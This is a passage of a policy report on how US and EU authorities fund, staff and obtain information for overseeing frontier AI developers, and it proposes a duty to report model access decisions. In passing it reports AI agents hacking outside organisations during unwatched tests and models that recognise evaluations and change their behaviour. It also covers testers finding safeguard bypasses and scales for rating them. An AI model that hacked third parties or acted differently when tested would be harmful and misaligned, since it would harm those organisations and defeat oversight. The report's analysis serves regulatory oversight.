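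The larger proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that it included $100 million for CAISI, more than IFP's full version would cost. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the draft's provisions on the centre to an older bipartisan bill. The draft would also take CAISI out of NIST and, according to Transformer, have it license the private auditors who check developers. This would give the centre authority over the auditors, though developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

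The draft has stalled because it would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which most Democrats oppose. Its sponsors have since tried to pass it in pieces. On 23 July they introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would apply stricter rules to larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

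The administration doesn't have to wait for them. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can move about 70% of the agency's laboratory account, which is about $1.1 billion. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money. The other laboratories would lose that amount, and officials who wanted CAISI to have less influence would have no reason to move it.

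### Hiring people who could work for a developer

Funding helps only if the government can use it to hire technical experts. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), by Mahmood of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, reports that most federal employees in 2025 could earn no more than $195,200 in salary, or $250,600 with bonuses. The median software engineer at an AI company earned over $500,000 that year. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that new PhDs often get twice the federal cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. Recruits may also have to sell shares in a former employer.

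The government has several ways round its usual hiring rules.

| Route | What it supplies | How long it takes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | Regular staff, without the usual ranking of candidates | Weeks to a few months | Ordinary pay caps |
| US Tech Force | Technologists for one or two years | Depends on the next cohort | They leave soon after learning the job |
| Secondment | Experts from universities, non-profits and federally funded laboratories | Weeks to months, once the employer agrees | Generally closed to company staff |
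| Part-time reserve | Company engineers for up to 130 days a year | A small pilot could start under existing law | They still work for companies |
| Special expert posts | Up to 15 people at about $290,000 | Needs the AI Security and Innovation Act | Very few posts |
| Federally funded laboratory | Dozens to hundreds of researchers outside civil service pay rules | 12 to 18 months from public notice | Needs steady funding and expert supervision |

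A security clearance can add half a year or more to any of these routes, though much testing doesn't require one.

Direct hiring is the simplest option. The personnel office has authorised it for AI jobs until 2028, but it only speeds up selection among people who have already applied. The US Tech Force, which began in December 2025 and plans cohorts of 1,000, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, so it seems to have no trouble attracting applicants. But that figure doesn't show how many of those people could find a universal jailbreak.

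Secondments work well for borrowing a specialist. The part-time reserve that Mahmood proposes would bring in the people who know the newest models best, but they would be poorly placed to make access decisions. An engineer who spends the rest of the year at OpenAI should not help decide whether to restrict a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. That engineer could still help CAISI design a test for every company's models.

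The laboratory would take the longest to set up but could add the most technical capacity. A university or non-profit would run it for the Commerce Department under a long-term contract, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA, and could pay more than the civil service. FAS suggests starting with a few dozen researchers for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. A comparable software institute has about 700 staff and an annual budget of $130 million. The government's existing cybersecurity laboratory took 17 months from the first public notice to the final contract. Developers would release several generations of AI models in that time, so CAISI could plan on a laboratory for licensing decisions in 2028 but would need other help until then.

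Higher pay might matter less than the gap suggests. UK AISI has advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000 (around $190,000), roughly half of it an allowance on top of the civil service salary. That is slightly less than the American cap. Hiring costs more in San Francisco than in London, but UK AISI has evidently found enough people who will accept a public salary. CAISI has found some too, including Paul Christiano, who once led the alignment team at OpenAI and was CAISI's head of AI safety in July.

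FAS argues that researchers will accept lower pay for the freedom to choose important problems and publish their findings, and cites industry researchers who have sought university jobs. CAISI could offer the same freedom until the administration stopped it from publishing. Anyone at Anthropic who was considering joining will also have noticed what happened to Burns. The government can raise salaries to make up for some of this, but letting staff publish would cost less.

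### What drug companies' fees bought

One way to pay for expertise is to charge the firms being regulated, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and by the 1980s companies and patients were complaining about the wait. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge for reviews. In return, the FDA accepted targets. By 1997 it was to decide on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority ones within six.

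The FDA spent much of the fee money on reviewers. Its drug-review staff grew from about 1,300 in 1992 to around 2,200 in 2001. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. Approval times had already begun to fall before the fees, so the fees can't account for the whole drop. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that reviews got faster as the FDA gained staff, regardless of who paid for the staff, so tax funding could have sped up reviews just as much.

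Drug companies' share of the funding for the FDA's work on human drugs has grown to about two-thirds. The fee for a full application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $4.3 million in fiscal 2025. The law authorizing the fees expires every five years, so the agency regularly negotiates with the industry over the fees and the targets that come with them. Critics say that this teaches the FDA to treat companies as customers. Until 2002, the FDA also could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after they reached the market, when rare side effects often first appear.

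It is harder to say whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. The General Accounting Office found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 3.1% for 1985–1992 and 3.5% for 1993–2000, a difference too small to mean much. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, though the estimate was very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their conclusion. It is at least plausible that reviewers racing a deadline miss things.

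Fees could pay for AI testing too. Five developers could cover IFP's $84 million with about $17 million each. But the FDA collects fees from hundreds of companies, so it can risk displeasing any one of them. An AI agency would get a fifth of its budget from each of five developers, and would have to dismiss staff if one left the market or moved its work abroad. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the fee in law, sending the money to the Treasury and deciding CAISI's budget separately. It could also copy a safeguard in the drug law, which lets the FDA collect fees only while Congress keeps its own funding for drug review above a set level.

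IFP suggests a NIST foundation, a non-profit through which companies and charities could support CAISI's projects. This needs more caution than compulsory fees, because a donor can stop giving after an unwelcome test result.

### What the FAA missed in Boeing's work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new airliner is safe, and for decades it has delegated some of this work to the manufacturers' own engineers. Under the system it used for the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing chose and managed the employees who checked its designs on the government's behalf. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, while the FAA office that oversaw them had around 45.

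The FAA could decide which parts of the certification to keep. It began by delegating 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down without the pilot's command, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. In its first safety analysis, Boeing told the FAA that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, and important FAA engineers didn't learn of the change. Boeing had also presented MCAS as an extension of an existing system, so it attracted less attention than a new system would have.

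In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, during a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people, and the United States grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

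The FAA had the legal authority to take back any of the 79 plans or refuse to certify the aircraft, but it had too few people who understood the design well enough to know which plan to take back. It also relied on Boeing employees whose independence was doubtful. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents from this group reported possible undue pressure.

The same thing could easily happen with AI models, because developers change them after outsiders have tested them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A licensor that tests one version and relies on the developer to report important changes is in roughly the FAA's position in 2016. The licensor needs at least enough staff to ask what has changed and to repeat the tests that matter.

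It doesn't follow that the government should do all the checking. The FAA's acting head told senators after the second crash that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency had an interest in defending its system, but even a fraction of that number would have been a lot of engineers. American aviation had also had a very good safety record for years under delegation. The FAA's mistake was to keep delegating work after it could no longer tell whether Boeing was doing it properly.

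### Whether public testers can keep up

A sceptic can accept all this and still think the effort hopeless, because developers will always pay more and move faster, leaving public testers to examine old models with staff whose skills are out of date. The usual reply is that checking a model takes far fewer people than building one. FAS makes a similar argument about money, noting that creating a leading model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while experiments on a finished model need computing worth a few million a year.

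The reply is right about some kinds of checking. A tester needs to find only one way past a safeguard to show that it fails, and UK AISI found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Testing what a model can do is also fairly cheap once the test exists. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168.

A small public team can show that a developer's claim about a safeguard is overconfident much more easily than it can certify that the claim is true. If three government engineers attack a filter for a week and fail, they have learned only that it withstood that much effort. A foreign intelligence service might assign 50 people for a year. To rule out a bypass with any confidence, the testers would need resources closer to the attacker's, or to the developer's 700,000 hours.

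The government can afford to pay technical staff more. Paying all 150 of IFP's technical staff $500,000 instead of the federal cap would add about $46 million a year, which is a large sum for CAISI but a small one for a government with an $831 billion military budget. The main obstacle is legal, since Congress would have to lift the cap and its current bill would do so for only 15 people. Even without the cap, the government could not match what companies offer a handful of star researchers. It probably doesn't need to, because most testing doesn't require the people who invent new ways to train models.

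The slow pace of government budgeting is a more serious problem, and higher salaries won't fix it. The administration drew up its 2027 budget request before Mythos Preview existed, and CAISI may not be able to spend any increase until well into 2027. By then, at the pace UK AISI estimated in February, models would be completing hacking tasks several times as long as when officials wrote the request. A reserve that CAISI could spend without waiting for the next budget would help. So would a standing right to test each new version, because CAISI currently gets access by agreement and a developer unhappy with the results could stop cooperating.

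## Duties on developers to share information with the state

CAISI's testing depends on developers' goodwill. A law could instead impose an information-sharing duty, which would require developers to give the state specified facts, documents or access to models. In the delegation model, verified disclosure let a less informed authority make the decision itself without deciding badly. But legislators wrote most existing duties to prevent catastrophes, and few of these duties cover who may use a restricted model.

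### Four kinds of information

Suppose an official wants to check whether a developer was right to give a telephone company access to its best hacking model and refuse a water company. The official would need four kinds of information:

- Test results: what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and which tests the developer ran.
- Model access, so that the state's own testers can repeat those tests with the safeguards on and off.
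- Usage and misuse data: what approved users did, which accounts the developer closed, and why it treated the two applicants differently.
- Facts about unreleased and internal systems, such as whether a stronger model is about to make the restriction pointless.

Information about internal systems is the hardest for the state to get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that outsiders can learn about a model on sale from sources such as user complaints and press coverage, but a model that only the company's staff use leaves no such traces. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards, and staff may let them edit code or start training runs.

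| Channel | What it delivers | Who receives it | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All four kinds, though less on internal systems | The Commission's AI Office | Two weeks for a new top-tier model, 2 to 15 days for serious incidents under the Code of Practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Test summaries, incidents, summaries of internal risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, quarterly for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
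| New York's RAISE Act | The same, plus a register of developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for incidents, otherwise as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| CAISI agreements | Model access | CAISI | None made public | None |
| Anthropic's June 2026 commitments | Model access, bypasses, misuse patterns | Several US agencies | "Quickly" | The Commerce Department could bring back export controls |

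### What the European Commission can demand

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the EU's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over leading AI models. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's test for the most capable models, or of learning that it will. Article 91 (consolidated text of July 2026) lets the Commission demand the developer's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if the developer's answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a large-scale risk.

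Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, the Commission can ask for access to everything the developer's own employees can reach, including the weights and the machines that host the model. It can set a minimum speed, so a company can't comply by offering a connection too slow for the tests. It can also make the developer stop logging what the evaluators do. This keeps the company from learning the test questions and training its next model on them, but it also removes a record of the tests. UK AISI's agents attacked real targets this summer while nobody was watching the tests, and a developer's logs might be the first place such an attack showed up.

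The Commission can hire outside experts to do the testing, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The firms best at testing models have usually worked for the companies that make them, so a strict reading of this rule would exclude many of the best candidates.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses access or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in annual sales is €600 million. A false statement to the Commission is therefore much more expensive than one to CAISI.

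Developers must also report serious incidents without being asked. Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires them to do so "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, sets the deadlines. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 to report serious harm to someone's health or to property, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the report must cover the chain of events, the people affected and the root cause, and that developers must update it every four weeks and submit a final version within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

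For access licensing, these powers have two gaps. First, the Act doesn't expressly require a developer to report whom it admitted to a restricted model, whom it refused or whom it removed. The Commission could ask, but only if it needed the answer to assess compliance, for example to judge whether vetting was an adequate safeguard. Second, Kwon and Casper found that when a company uses a model only internally, the Commission mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety process. The company doesn't have to submit the detailed report on what the model can do until it puts the model on the market.

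### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission has been slow at first to use these powers. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 1 September it announced that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had hacked outside organisations during tests that summer.

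*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. This is the best available evidence that a legal duty can add to what companies share voluntarily, though the public doesn't know what was missing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of, so the Commission is asking about internal testing as well as products.

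On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In the more than four months since OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, it had released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

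Part of the delay is deliberate. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where those fail. That is a reasonable way to find out whether a company broke the law, but it is much too slow for deciding whether a hospital should get a model this month. The Commission can order a model off the market before it opens proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence, at first sight, shows a breach of the Act.

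Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Kwon and Casper read the exemptions narrowly. One covers systems built solely for scientific research, and the other covers testing before a model goes on the market or into service. On that reading, a company could not rely on the second exemption for tests of a model it was already selling. No court has ruled on either exemption.

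### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's nearly identical RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report before they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents. Developers must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every quarter, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

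The quarterly summary is unusual because it covers systems that never go on sale. But Kwon and Casper note that the states get only a summary and have no independent way to check it. Both laws also call for an assessment before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively".

California's SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the biggest failure of access control so far, in which people used Mythos Preview through a contractor's login in April. The law counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. These people did not take the weights, and nobody has reported an injury.

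The fines are also small. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual sales brings in in less than half an hour. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity.

### Voluntary channels in Washington

The CAISI agreements give the government access to the models themselves, which the state laws do not. No public account of the agreements mentions a duty to share usage data, and developers can withdraw without penalty.

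Anthropic promised more when the government lifted the June export controls. In its post of 30 June, it committed to giving officials early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its staff would work alongside the government's testers. It would also notify officials of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, send them new safeguards to test, and show them its reports on attackers before publication. Anthropic also offered a share of its computing power, which would help an office that can't afford many large searches for bypasses.

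These promises cover test results, model access and misuse, but Anthropic decides what counts as "significant" and how fast "quickly" is. The Commerce Department's letter also required cooperation on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models, according to DW. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described the letter's conditions as requirements for getting back online.

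Commerce can enforce the conditions only by bringing back the controls. That threat is severe but poorly suited to minor breaches. Officials are unlikely to take a product away from millions of people because a report arrived three days late, and Anthropic knows it. A fine that rose with each day of delay would be more credible. The conditions also bind only Anthropic, because it was the company that had lost its models.

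Anthropic's post includes a draft scale for the severity of a bypass, which every developer could use. It scores how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the technique in Amazon's report would have scored low on the first two. If officials and developers had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have debated the technique's severity using the same measures.

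### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually see only what a company chooses to show them. On 15 October 2026, however, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, access similar to its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. In November OpenAI announced a similar scheme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

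Someone who works inside a company can learn things that nobody outside would think to ask about. An outside tester who has four days with a finished model can establish that a filter fails. An evaluator based at the company could also find out that engineers had warned about the filter a month earlier, or that staff were already using a stronger model without the filter.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' authority, though. A bank examiner works for the state, has legal powers and can't be asked to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, and none of the four organisations is known for studying how a company picks its customers. An assessor testing a model for deception might never see the list of applicants the company rejected.

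Both companies also keep some control over what the evaluators publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Some control is reasonable because a published recipe for a bypass would help attackers. But a licensor may need the details that the company removes, such as how the bypass works or which customer leaked a login. A delay also matters if open models will soon catch up.

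The companies could solve much of this by sending the state an unredacted copy. They could then redact the secret from the public version without hiding it from the people who review the decision. California already has a similar rule, which requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the full version for five years.

### Reports about weaknesses in encryption

The most consequential disclosure of 2026 seems to have been voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in encryption. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. In it, the companies said that the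 weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

No existing statute would clearly have gotten this information to the government sooner, because it concerned what models could do in a laboratory and nobody had been hurt. In California, it might eventually have appeared as a line in a quarterly summary. The companies evidently saw a reason to tell the government early, perhaps that they too would suffer if the encryption protecting their model weights failed.

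But the NSA's reported response could lead other developers to report discoveries late or describe them vaguely, for fear of being asked to stop working on them. The NSA also has two conflicting jobs, protecting American communications and breaking into foreign ones, so it may want a weakness repaired or kept secret. In 2017 hackers leaked an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, and attackers then used the flaw in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

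In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for disclosing weaknesses in encryption carefully without slowing the research, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. If she is right, the people who maintain encryption standards need to know about a weakness about as much as the NSA does. A duty to report should therefore specify who else must be told and by when, so that the first agency to hear of a weakness doesn't decide this alone.

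### Systems that officials have never heard of

A regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because the regulator can't demand the facts that would show a developer is covered until it has shown that the developer is covered. Their example is a proposed federal law that would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and weights. The law would ban deploying a model without complying, but the ban would apply only when the model was released outside the company. A company could therefore break the rules with an internal model for years before anyone noticed.

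The simplest solution is to require developers to report to the state without being asked. Article 52 of the EU AI Act does this for individual models. The RAISE Act does it for companies, which must register before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York and renew every two years, although the register doesn't list their models. A company can still withhold information, so insiders need a safe way to report that it has done so. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel that the AI Office has opened for people who work with developers. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel, but it protects only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. A sales manager who saw the company favour an investor's firm over a hospital would need protection from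 another law.

Access decisions are easier to discover than internal models because every rejected applicant knows about at least one decision, though not how the company treated other applicants.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A state that could read everyone's conversations with an AI model would learn about people's illnesses, lawsuits and politics. Customers who objected when Anthropic stored such records would object far more if the government had a copy. American law may also forbid some of this sharing. The Stored Communications Act restricts what many online services can give the government without legal process or the user's consent, though how far it covers AI chats is unsettled.

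An official can usually review an access decision without reading users' conversations. To compare the telephone company with the water company, the official needs the two applications, the rule the developer applied and a note of any misuse. If a case depends on what a user typed, the official can ask a judge for that user's records. But where customers store their own logs under Anthropic's newer arrangement, Anthropic can't report what is in them. For the most restricted tiers, a state could require those customers to keep the logs for a fixed time and hand them over if a court orders it.

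Trade secrets raise a similar worry, especially if the reviewing official might later work for a competitor. The EU's rules on its own investigations offer a partial model. When a company under investigation wants to see unredacted evidence from others, only named outside lawyers and experts may read it. For three years afterwards, they must report any job they take with that company or a competitor. A licensing body could put the same conditions on its reviewers. Leaks would still happen occasionally, and a developer's loss from a leaked weight file could be enormous, so testers should examine weights on the developer's premises and not take copies.

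### Reports that nobody reads

An agency needs enough staff to examine the information developers give it. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If the office questioned 30 companies in depth, it would have little more than one safety employee for each. A developer could hide a problem from so small a staff by disclosing it somewhere in 10,000 pages of documents.

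Reviewers can check a developer's access decisions by reading a random sample. Suppose a developer makes 2,000 decisions in a quarter and 5% of them break its own published criteria. A reviewer who picks 60 files at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad decision. At two hours a file, the review would take one person three weeks. The developer doesn't know which files the reviewer will pick, so it has a reason to get all of them right. Sampling is much worse at catching a single corrupt decision. To catch one, the reviewer would need a tip or a rule that sends certain files, such as those of the developer's investors, to a human every time.

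Reports also have some value later, even if nobody reads them when they are filed. After an attack, investigators can compare what a company told the state with what its engineers knew at the time. A company takes a bigger risk by lying in a signed, dated statement than by staying silent when nobody has asked.

### A widening gap in understanding

Disclosure might fail even if developers are honest and officials have time to read what they receive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, in cases ranging from sentencing software used by American judges to the voluntary promises of leading laboratories. Forcing a company to disclose solves most of the problem when the obstacle is commercial secrecy. But Rost argues that even full access to the weights and training logs does not solve most of it if the model can recognise a test and change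 its behaviour.

The evidence is limited because one person rated all six cases and the most capable models also happened to have the weakest institutions. Rost accepts that the comparison can't separate the two explanations. But the worry fits what UK AISI found with models that suspected they were being evaluated.

As models improve, the test results that developers share with the state become harder to understand, but a list of who got access, when, and under which rule does not. Misuse data may also become harder to understand, because developers increasingly rely on AI systems to search their records for attacks. An official may have no way to check why such a system flagged one account and not another.

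Officials can check whether a developer's monitoring system works without knowing how the model works. A state could open 20 test accounts, have its staff attempt a realistic but harmless attack from each, and count how many appear in the developer's reports. If the developer claims to catch 90% of such attempts but reports only 12 of the 20, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, because a system with a 90% catch rate would catch 12 or fewer less than once in 2,000 such tests. The test would gradually become less useful if the monitoring system learned to recognise government accounts, so the testers would have to keep changing their methods.

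### A duty to report access decisions

A law meant for reviewing access decisions could be fairly short.

| Element | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any developer that limits a model or capability to approved users, or that has a model performing as well as a restricted one on the state's tests |
| Contents | A launch file with all tests run, including failures; a log of admissions, refusals and removals with reasons; reports of bypasses and misuse; a register of unreleased models stronger than any the developer sells |
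| Deadline | Launch file 14 days before outside users get access; log entries within two working days for the highest tier and monthly for others; severe bypasses and unauthorised access within 24 hours of discovery, lesser ones within ten days; new models on the register within two weeks |
| Verification | Testing of any listed version with employee-level access, random samples of the log, test accounts, and a protected channel for all staff |
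| Confidentiality | Conversations stay with the developer unless a judge orders otherwise; a small civilian unit holds customers' names; the public gets the criteria and yearly counts |
| Sanction | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for false or missing reports, daily fines for late ones, and a ban on admitting new users in serious cases |

The law covers developers that don't restrict their models because otherwise a company could avoid the paperwork by releasing a dangerous model to everyone. The launch file has to list every test because officials can learn from a developer's silence only if they know what it could have told them, as Grossman's apple example showed. Two weeks' notice would fit within the 30 days of early access that the executive order already allows.

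The log should also record any request from an official to add or remove a customer. An inspector general could then see whether OpenAI or the White House chose the first users of GPT-5.6, which neither has said publicly. Each entry should note whether the applicant is an investor in the developer, which would have made Google's place in Project Glasswing easier to assess.

These rules would have changed how some of the incidents in 2026 were handled. Log entries would have been due in two days, so officials could have raised their suspicions about the South Korean telecoms company soon after Anthropic gave it Mythos. After Amazon reported its bypass, Anthropic would have had to send the government its own assessment within a day if the bypass looked severe. But Anthropic would probably have rated the bypass minor under the draft scale and taken up to ten days. The state would therefore need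 the right to demand the evidence at once when it heard of a bypass from someone else, and it should have to show the developer its own evidence in return. The rules would have done little about the intruders on Discord, because Anthropic couldn't have reported them before it noticed them.

The fine has to be large because the state won't catch every false report. If a developer gains €10 million by hiding a failed test and expects inspectors to catch one such case in five, a fine below €50 million leaves it better off lying on average. California's $1 million fine is far too low, while 3% of turnover is enough for any company with sales above about €1.7 billion. A developer that promptly reports its own failure should not be fined for reporting it, though it may still be liable for any harm. Without that protection, companies would have more reason to hide a failure the worse it was.
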